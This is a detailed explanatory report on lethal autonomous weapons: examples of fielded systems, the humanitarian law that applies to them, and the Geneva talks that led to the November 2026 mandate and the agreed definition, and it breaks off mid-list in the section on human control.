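# International rules for lethal autonomous weapons and the role of technical safeguards

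## What is an autonomous weapon, and what law already covers it?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on and sets its task, and its sensors and software then determine what it strikes, when and where. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention), a treaty with 128 states parties. In November 2026 they told an expert group to draft an international instrument on the subject by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The law of armed conflict, also called humanitarian law, already applies to every weapon. Some autonomous weapons entered service decades ago.

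An autonomous weapon carries a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the signal of an air-defence radar or the heat and outline of a tank. It attacks when its sensors register something that fits the profile. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC concluded that the user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

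An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, and a simple mine's target profile is little more than a weight on a plate. Machine learning matters to the debate because it could let weapons work in cluttered, changing surroundings and pick out individual people. States have since negotiated their own definition, which is based on the same functions.

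### From finding a target to striking it

Armed forces plan attacks in a cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting the goals, drawing up targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate in the third phase. Its steps are finding an object (a warm shape on a road), identifying it (a self-propelled gun), selecting it for attack over the truck behind it, and engaging it, which means applying force.

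A person can be involved in that sequence in three ways. An operator may have to approve each strike, which is called having a human "in the loop". An operator may instead supervise the weapon and be able to veto strikes, which is called having a human "on the loop". Or a commander may only specify the kind of target, the area and the time before launching the weapon. If the operator does nothing, a strike that requires approval won't happen, but one that is only subject to a veto will. The veto is also useful only if the operator has enough time and a good enough radio link to use it.

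A weapon therefore still counts as autonomous if an operator can veto its actions, at least in American usage. The US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems. The Pentagon reserves "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

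An ordinary armed drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target and orders the engagement. An American Reaper may hold its own course and altitude, but its crew watches video over a satellite link from a control station, picks the target and releases the missile.

Software that recommends targets is a separate category. Blanchard and Bruun describe "decision support systems" that filter intelligence, rank possible targets or propose a munition. One Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reaches a given place. An error in such software harms nobody until someone acts on the output, whereas an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it. But automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own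 judgement, can weaken the human check. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it adds little protection.

These categories describe how a weapon is used at least as much as its hardware. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision on each target.

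The same article gives a harder example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones start searching the area for them one by one. The US directive does not settle whether a human selected those tanks, and any treaty that relies on the word "select" will have the same problem.

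### What armed forces already use

The oldest examples defend ships. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on American and allied warships, can search for fast incoming objects, compute from their speed and course which ones threaten the ship, and fire. A crew member turns on the automatic mode and can stop the gun, although a sea-skimming missile leaves only seconds to do so. An earlier US Department of Defense directive allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people, in order to defend crewed platforms and installations against attacks that came suddenly or in overwhelming numbers.

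Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is an offensive weapon. Troops launch it from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It can circle there for up to nine hours, listening for radar emissions, and it dives onto any source that matches, without a person choosing the individual radar. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in a news article that Rešlová reproduces, observed that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. This is the main reason the Harpy has caused less alarm than newer designs. A matching signal is good evidence of a military object, but it doesn't show who is near that object.

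In 2021 the ICRC could still say that autonomous weapons were used mostly against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. The war in Ukraine has put pressure on all these limits, mainly because of jamming. A drone that depends on a radio link fails when the enemy jams the signal, so both sides have moved functions onto the drone itself.

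The most common result is machine-vision guidance for the last stretch of flight. The operator flies the drone by video and marks a target. Software then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, even after the drone loses its link to the operator. Ukrainian troops use this for the last few hundred metres, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the country's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, and that a human operator makes the final decision on target and strike. AI targeting spread widely on short-range quadcopters in 2025 and on fixed-wing strike drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

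Russia's mass-produced Molniya works in much the same way. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that its software tracks a high-contrast moving object after the operator has locked on, without recognising it as a tank or truck. The first version cost around $300, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. Under the definition used here, these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person selects the target before the software takes over. The drone can still hit something other than the selected target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris.

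The Hornet, an American-made munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, is harder to classify. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine used that many in the three months to early September 2026, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The weapon's optical system can detect, track and engage targets by itself. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, it can fly its route with little contact with the operator, acquire a target at 300 to 500 metres and dive. These capabilities are well attested, but the only public information on how often an operator confirmed the target before the dive is the Ukrainian ministry's general assurance.

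The best-documented case of full autonomy in this war is a Russian drone, the V2U. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, citing hardware found in intercepted drones. Those that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, but they did carry an Nvidia computing module able to run image-recognition software, reportedly a trained neural network called YOLOv5. Without a link, nobody can approve or veto a strike after launch. The drone's ability to pick its own target is inferred from the software and from behaviour in the field, and the technical evidence comes from one party to the war. CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and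 attacked. This is weaker evidence than the later drones, because V2Us still had modems a month after the incident and an operator could have intervened.

The best-known case is Libya, but the evidence there is much weaker. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that remotely operated drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter, had attacked retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Headlines about the first killer robots followed. But the passage describes how the weapons were programmed and leaves open whether any of them attacked in that mode. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. Artillery and rockets were also hitting the same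 forces, and the manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously. Inspecting the wreckage might not have settled the matter because, in Kallenborn's words, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

Some of the public disagreement over whether autonomous weapons exist is about definitions. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, calls them "already a reality", which is clearly right if the definition covers the Harpy. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* had more independent weapons in mind when he said that his side had only "task-level autonomy". Weapons are becoming more autonomous, and *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis,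 2026) reports Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

### The rules that already apply

Humanitarian law places its duties on states and on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, not on weapons. The expert group affirmed in 2019 that this law applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The basic rules on attacks, as customary law, also bind states that have not joined the treaty.

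Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A drone crew may strike a rocket launcher in an orchard but must not attack the farmer's tractor beside it. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become targets only through their use or location. A school, for example, loses its protection while a headquarters operates inside it and regains it when the staff leave. Targets of this second kind are much harder to write into a target profile. The ICRC gives the example of software that is designed to find temporary command centres but misclassifies a peaceful gathering as enemy activity because its training data did not reflect local religious or cultural practice.

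Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. One sniper on the roof does not justify a bomb that will bring down an occupied apartment block. Both the expected harm and the military advantage can change quickly. Destroying a bridge can bring a large advantage during an offensive but very little a week later. A commander who launches a weapon that will operate for several hours therefore has to judge proportionality before anyone knows the circumstances of each strike.

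Precautions are the practical steps of verifying the target, choosing the means that will spare civilians most, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A pilot who sees a school bus drive onto the bridge must break off the attack. If a V2U has no modem, no person can cancel its attack after launch, so only its software could do so.

The law also protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture). A machine-gunner, for example, is a lawful target until he surrenders by throwing down his weapon and raising his hands. Retreat alone does not give this protection, so the Libyan report, even on its worst reading, does not by itself describe a war crime.

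Legal review comes before any of this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Before an army buys a drone with a new image classifier, for instance, its lawyers and testers should establish whether commanders can reliably direct the drone at military targets in the towns where they expect to fight. The article does not prescribe a test method or require states to publish their findings. It also binds only parties to the protocol, which do not include Israel, Türkiye or the United States, where the makers of the Harpy, the Kargu-2 and the Hornet are respectively based. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

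The last relevant rule is the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". An army that fields a drone that uses facial recognition to find and attack people therefore cannot defend the weapon merely by pointing out that no treaty mentions it. Some lawyers think the clause can itself be grounds for prohibiting a weapon, while others read it as a reminder that older rules still apply.

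None of these rules limits how much of the work a commander may hand to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun see the legal concern as whether users can reasonably foresee and control the weapon's effects. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out the opposing views in a 2013 report. Critics argued that robots could never meet the law's requirements and that, even if they could, machines should not decide who dies. Proponents replied that robots should be judged against the conduct of human soldiers, "which is not always a very high standard".

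### How the Convention works

States have taken that argument to the Convention because it exists to turn general rules into specific ones. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes it as a framework treaty that applies two principles to particular weapons: the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The specific rules are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Supporters of new rules prefer the laser protocol as a precedent because states agreed to it before the weapon had spread.

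A protocol binds only the states that consent to it. A country joining the Convention must accept at least two protocols and may accept the others later or not at all. The United States joined in 1995 with the protocols on fragments and mines, and accepted those on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants only in 2009. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it.

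Getting a text that far is the harder part. The parties meet every year, with a larger review conference about every five years. The expert group does the detailed work in between, and the UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists ten days of meetings for it in 2026. All these bodies decide by consensus, meaning that no state present formally objects, so one government can block a protocol even if it never intended to join and could not have been bound by it.

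## How did the talks reach the decision of November 2026?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention for twelve years without agreeing on any binding rule. For most of that time, a large group of states has wanted to negotiate a treaty, and a much smaller group, including the United States and Russia, has refused. Because the parties decide by consensus, each round has ended with a mandate (the written task they give the expert group) that both camps could accept. The mandates have still become more ambitious. The parties asked the expert group to explore the subject in 2016, to draft elements of a possible instrument in 2023, and to write the instrument itself in 2026.

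### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties took up the subject in November 2013, a few months after Heyns's report, and held informal meetings of experts in May 2014, in 2015 and in 2016. Engineers, lawyers and officers briefed the diplomats, but nobody had the authority to negotiate.

Decision 1 of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) set up the expert group. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any party may send one. It was due to meet in August 2017, but the session was cancelled because several governments had not paid their dues. The group began work that November.

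Within a year the camps of 2026 were recognisable. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument that would guarantee "meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets, but the United States and Russia would not agree. The group settled for guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the parties endorsed the full list in November 2019. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies and that people remain accountable. They also call on states to review new weapons, protect them against hacking and theft, and assess risks during design and testing. Under the eleventh, the interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. The list prohibits nothing and does not define an autonomous weapon, so it committed governments to little that they had not already accepted. It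 names the Convention as the appropriate place for the talks, and states that do not want to negotiate elsewhere have relied on that ever since.

Supporters of a treaty made their first serious attempt to turn principles into law at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, where they sought a mandate to negotiate. Russia and India opposed new binding rules, the United States offered a voluntary code of conduct, and the attempt failed. The conference gave the expert group ten more days in 2022 to consider proposals.

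Pressure then came from outside the Convention. On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. When the Convention's parties met from 15 to 17 November, they agreed on something more modest, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces. *UNGA 1C80*, a statement by the Government of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, quotes the central phrase: "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" here are draft provisions. The words "without prejudging its nature" allowed opponents of a treaty to join the drafting, because a government could help write a provision without accepting that it would ever become law.

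The arrangement worked better than the previous ones. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair introduced a "rolling text" at the second session of 2024, and delegations worked through successive versions in formal sessions and many informal consultations. In November 2025 Brazil submitted a paper on behalf of states that wanted to begin negotiations. Some of these states had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its elements by consensus. They include a working definition of the weapons and a list of measures for using them lawfully, but the group did not agree on new bans.

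### The votes in New York

No single government can stop a text in the General Assembly, because a majority is enough to pass it. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, but they show how many governments want the talks to move faster. The drafts go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every UN member a vote.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
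|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly votes again some weeks after the committee, with slightly different attendance. It adopted the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6.

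The vote totals hardly changed while the requests became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged two days of consultations, held in New York in May 2025. The 2025 resolution called on the expert group to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations. On 29 October 2026 the committee approved a new draft, with China abstaining. According to the Japanese report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the draft urged the Convention's parties to go ahead and negotiate an instrument.

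The largest change is in the vote of the United States, which supported the 2023 resolution but has opposed its successors since 2025. India no longer votes against the resolutions.

The 163 states that voted in favour may not all want a ban, or even a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a political declaration and a state can vote for negotiations while intending to argue for a weak text. Stop Killer Robots counted far fewer supporters of binding law in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the coalition published halfway through the Review Conference. Even that title slightly overstates the support, since the legal news site Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

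### The dispute over observers

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, less than three weeks after the vote. The Secretary-General and the Red Cross had renewed their appeal in August. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted their warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". In September, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had passed on their view that the conference was the clearest available path to treaty negotiations.

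Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traced the dispute to the rights of observers such as the Red Cross, campaign organisations and the European Union. Observers have no say in decisions, but by custom they may attend, submit papers and speak after the states.

Russia had set out its case at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate complained that observers had used the meetings of 2022 and 2023, the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, to make "accusatory, politicized statements" against states parties. He argued that Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure gives observers no automatic right to speak in plenary, and that they should keep to their fields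 of competence. Russia accepted the rules for the preparatory meeting only, and said its consent would be "null and void" if observers accused any state of anything. The chair noted the remarks and the meeting confirmed the rules without objection, which postponed the argument to November.

The dispute was by then three years old. In November 2023, Russia's objection to observers forced the whole annual meeting into informal mode, and the outcome document was negotiated behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. That meeting also produced the 2023 mandate. In 2025 the parties to the Convention's mines protocol held their yearly conference without an agreed agenda or rules of procedure, according to a United Nations report. The Convention's annual meeting that year was given one day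 instead of the usual three and lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 13 No. 5* records that delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

Even finding a president had taken time. It was the Non-Aligned Movement's turn to provide one, but the movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had no candidate. The Western group nominated the Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, only in June 2026.

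The Review Conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. 日本時事新聞, citing the final document, reports that the parties also failed to agree on the preamble of their declaration and could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference. The document does not identify the states that objected. Russia's part in the opening-day blockage is well documented, but the public record does not establish whether it was the only objector each time in the later failures. The parties could still make other decisions by consensus, and they reached the decision on autonomous weapons this way.

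### Four versions of the mandate

The expert group's task ended with the conference, so the parties had to decide what it should do next, if anything. They had three proposals to consider. The United States submitted one on 4 November, and seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) submitted another on 13 November. The third, in a conference paper, resembled the seven-state plan but added a year. The table compares the proposals with the text the parties adopted.

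| Mandate | What the group would write | By when | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report to the Review Conference in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference paper | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

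The United States argued mainly that governments could apply a voluntary text immediately and update it as technology changed. The seven states thought the open questions had been discussed enough and that negotiators should now settle them. The Non-Aligned Movement also submitted a paper calling for a binding instrument.

Delegates negotiated until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. 日本時事新聞 notes that the result combines the conference paper's deadline with the American proposal's yearly meeting time, and adopts neither side's position on legal force. This combination leaves less time to negotiate a thorough text. The group will have 20 days of formal sessions in 2027 and 2028, whereas the seven states wanted 25 and the conference paper offered 30. Even the American plan allowed 30 days before its first version was due. Informal consultations can make up some of the difference, as they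 did between 2024 and 2026, but small delegations find them harder to keep up with.

The adopted mandate requires the group to draft, by consensus, an instrument that specifies which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group starts from the elements of September 2026, which the conference formally endorsed. It must also consider whether humanitarian law needs to be codified and developed, which allows for new rules but does not guarantee them.

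The word "negotiate" does not appear, so each government can still maintain, up to the last day, that it never agreed to make a treaty. Delegates will presumably negotiate over the wording just as hard without it.

The mandate postpones the question of legal form to the group's final report, which must recommend what kind of instrument this should be, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The report also requires consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation in 2028 just as it could block a negotiating mandate in 2026, and the mandate includes no fallback if that happens.

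In its first year, the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting from 10 to 12 November. The conference estimated the cost of the ten days at $348,700 and added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the Convention.

Treaty supporters had a practical reason to accept these terms. Without a new mandate, the expert group would have had nothing to do in 2027, and the elements would have remained a list in a report. The opponents also compromised, since the United States had wanted five years and an explicitly voluntary text.

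### Reactions

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had brokered the deal, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Some negotiators were less enthusiastic, telling reporters that the agreement was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament could still function, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

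The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but saw the number of governments in favour as a strong signal. The ICRC and the Secretary-General had jointly set a deadline of 2026 for a treaty, which will pass before negotiations formally begin. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the "lowest common denominator". Reaching Critical Will had used the same phrase for the 2023 mandate, which led to an agreed text within three years.

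News agencies disagreed on whether the talks had achieved anything. Reuters ran the headline *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News, said the effort to set rules had "run aground".

Most accounts mainly blame the United States for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the US working paper supports that view. Jurist also blames Russia, which maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Russia's votes in New York are consistent with that account, but its best-documented interventions in Geneva concerned procedure. Because the United States openly opposed the mandate, Russia may not have needed to do so.

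## What have states agreed an instrument should say?

The agreed elements of September 2026 take up about twenty paragraphs of the expert group's final report. They define an autonomous weapon, confirm that humanitarian law applies to it, rule out uses that were already unlawful, and list ways to keep people in control. The definition and the practical measures contain more that is new than the firm duties, which mostly repeat existing law.

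The wording went through six drafts in under nine months. UNODA (2026) lists rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, two sets of suggestions by the chair, and a revised draft of 3 September. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, opened the last session on 31 August by reminding delegates that they had only 30 more hours in the room, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of machine-made transcripts. On the Friday evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

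### The definition, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 covers combinations of weapons and technical components that can find a target and fatally strike it without any action by the operator. In den Bosch called this a "working characterization", and one of the sub-paragraphs allows states to revise it.

The group began with a simpler definition in its July 2024 draft, which described a weapon that "after activation, can select and engage a target" without further human intervention. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British disarmament group Article 36, reproduces that version. The Congressional Research Service (2025) recorded that by November 2024 the weapon had to "identify and/or select" its target. The December 2025 draft required all three functions: identifying, selecting and engaging. On a strict reading, that definition excludes a weapon that chooses among objects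 a person has already identified. Few weapons are likely to be excluded this way, because software usually has to recognise an object before it can pick it out from several.

The adopted text opens with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The chair's previous wording required "functionally integrated" components, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) by Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter. Sari explains that the change matters because the old wording counted a component as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. It excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without the station.

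In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording means the same as the old and avoids a term they understood in different ways. Sari doubts this. In a networked force, one drone may spot a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. These parts work together for one attack and then form new combinations, so nobody can list the weapon's components in advance. Israel had the opposite worry, that the old phrase was ambiguous and potentially too broad.

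The most important words in the definition are "is capable of". Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch put several understandings on record, which appear in a United Nations transcript of 4 September. These words apply to everything that follows them in the definition. Neither the purpose a weapon was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on both and did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the definition by calling it defensive or by delivering it with its autonomous mode switched off.

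Sari objects that the word "capability", read literally, could also cover sensors and computers merely because they might contribute to an attack. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. The text requires the combination to have the capability, rather than each part, so a lone radar is not an autonomous weapon. But a reviewer would still have to decide which radars belong to the combination, and paragraph 25 gives little guidance on that.

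The phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" was added last. On 31 August the chair had suggested "with lethal force", which Greece and Israel supported. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber and "less than lethal" weapons, and Denmark pointed out that the law's rules on weapons do not depend on lethality. The draft of 3 September had only "with force". The adopted phrase is closer to what Greece and Israel wanted.

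Taken alone, the definition's wording would exclude any weapon on a mission in which nobody dies. The understandings set out by In den Bosch prevent this. The capability test also applies to the manner of engagement, so a weapon that can kill is covered even when it destroys an empty truck. He said delegates must read the definition together with a sub-paragraph on effects, which confirms this. A weapon that can wreck equipment but cannot kill anyone still seems to fall outside the definition. A speaker from Nottingham University had complained that even the milder draft ranked death above injury and damage, although the principle of distinction protects civilian objects as well as civilian lives.

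The definition ends with "without intervention by a human being operating the system". As in American usage, it depends on what a weapon is capable of, so a weapon whose supervisor can veto its strikes still counts.

A further sub-paragraph covers target choice. A weapon remains within the definition if its operator only sets the characteristics of possible targets. It is excluded if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch recorded that such a group might be "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A class of targets within which the system chooses for itself does not qualify. No delegation contested these understandings when he invited comments, but they are in the meeting's record and not in the adopted text.

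### Three weapons under paragraph 25

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, although it entered service decades ago. Its crew gives it a category of target but does not choose the individual missile, and it can kill because it can bring down a crewed aircraft. On the chair's reading, its defensive purpose is irrelevant, as is the presence of a crew member ready to stop it. A navy that objects could ask for an exemption later, because the December draft expressly left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

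The Harpy, which dives onto any radar that matches its target profile, is the easiest weapon to place within the definition. A class of radars is a category, the munition finds the individual emitter, and radars often have crews. But if a commander locates one particular radar and launches a Harpy at it, the attack falls under the exclusion because the commander has determined a specific target. This is so even though the munition might dive onto a different radar if the first went silent. Paragraph 25 defines the weapon by what it can do and then excludes it according to how people use it, so the same Harpy could meet the definition in one attack but not in another. Lawyers who review it before purchase would have to assume that it will be used autonomously.

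A drone that homes on a vehicle its operator picked is outside the definition. This exclusion applies to the Molniya and most of the machine-vision drones in Ukraine, as long as the operator actually picks the vehicle. Norway said on 1 September that it understood the exclusion narrowly, according to the United Nations transcript. In Norway's view, it would cover one vehicle with a known licence plate or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", but not three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, because being enemy fighters does not make them a group.

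The wording allows two answers in the harder case of the brigade's drone swarm and the tank formation. At launch the tanks are a specific group, so the swarm is excluded from the definition. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, they no longer share a place and time, and on Norway's reading the exclusion should lapse. On the chair's understanding, the exclusion depends on who determined the group, so the swarm would stay outside the definition throughout.

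States also disagreed about timing. An operator might lock a drone onto a truck at a checkpoint, and the drone might strike it later in a crowded market. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. The chair tried "the moment of engagement", the United Kingdom preferred "circumstances", and the United States proposed "the timing of attack". Singapore replied that people can only anticipate the circumstances of a future strike, not determine them. Israel considered the critical judgement complete once a person had chosen the target. China noted that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War and that their users never know the moment of engagement in advance. The condition, it said, would therefore fail to exclude many weapons that are not autonomous. The understandings that the chair recorded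 on the last day address who determined the target but do not mention timing.

### Existing law and the prohibitions

The five paragraphs after the definition restate the law. In the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), they affirm that the right to choose weapons is not unlimited, that humanitarian law binds people, not machines, and that the Martens clause applies. Delegates made no comment on four of the five when they went through the draft on 3 September.

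The other one affirmed that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States objected that some rules do depend on technology, such as the Convention's own protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. Russia wanted the phrase restored and, according to the United Nations transcript, argued that technology affects how the rules apply to a weapon but not whether they apply. Both points are correct and little depends on the outcome, but the exchange took up part of the last day and a half.

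The December draft then contained three prohibitions on use:

- weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or are indiscriminate, or that nobody could otherwise use lawfully
- weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires
- attacks by autonomous weapons on civilians or civilian objects

All three prohibitions cover conduct that humanitarian law already forbids. The prohibition on effects would matter most for machine learning, because a commander who cannot tell how a classifier will behave in a particular town could not lawfully use it there. The United States said on 3 September that it had consistently raised technical concerns about the prohibitions on effects and on attacks against civilians, and that both overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs.

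Russia wanted the text to say "must not be used" instead of "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use", and India sympathised. Norway conceded that the two mean more or less the same but wanted to keep "prohibited", as did Switzerland, Austria, Cuba, Panama and Peru. These states favour a "two-tier" instrument that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, and "prohibited" marks the first tier. The following evening, Türkiye counted paragraphs 31 and 32, which belong to this part of the text, among those phrased with "must", which suggests that Russia got its wording. The elements contain none of the wider bans that campaigners and many states have proposed, such as one on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

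On 3 September, In den Bosch also removed a paragraph on supply. In the December version, states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, though they could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that regretted the removal. Without the paragraph, the prohibitions cover the use of these weapons but not their manufacture or export.

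### Human judgement and control

Paragraphs 34 to 36 are the core of the elements. Their predecessor in the December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It then lists five measures that states should take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
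- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
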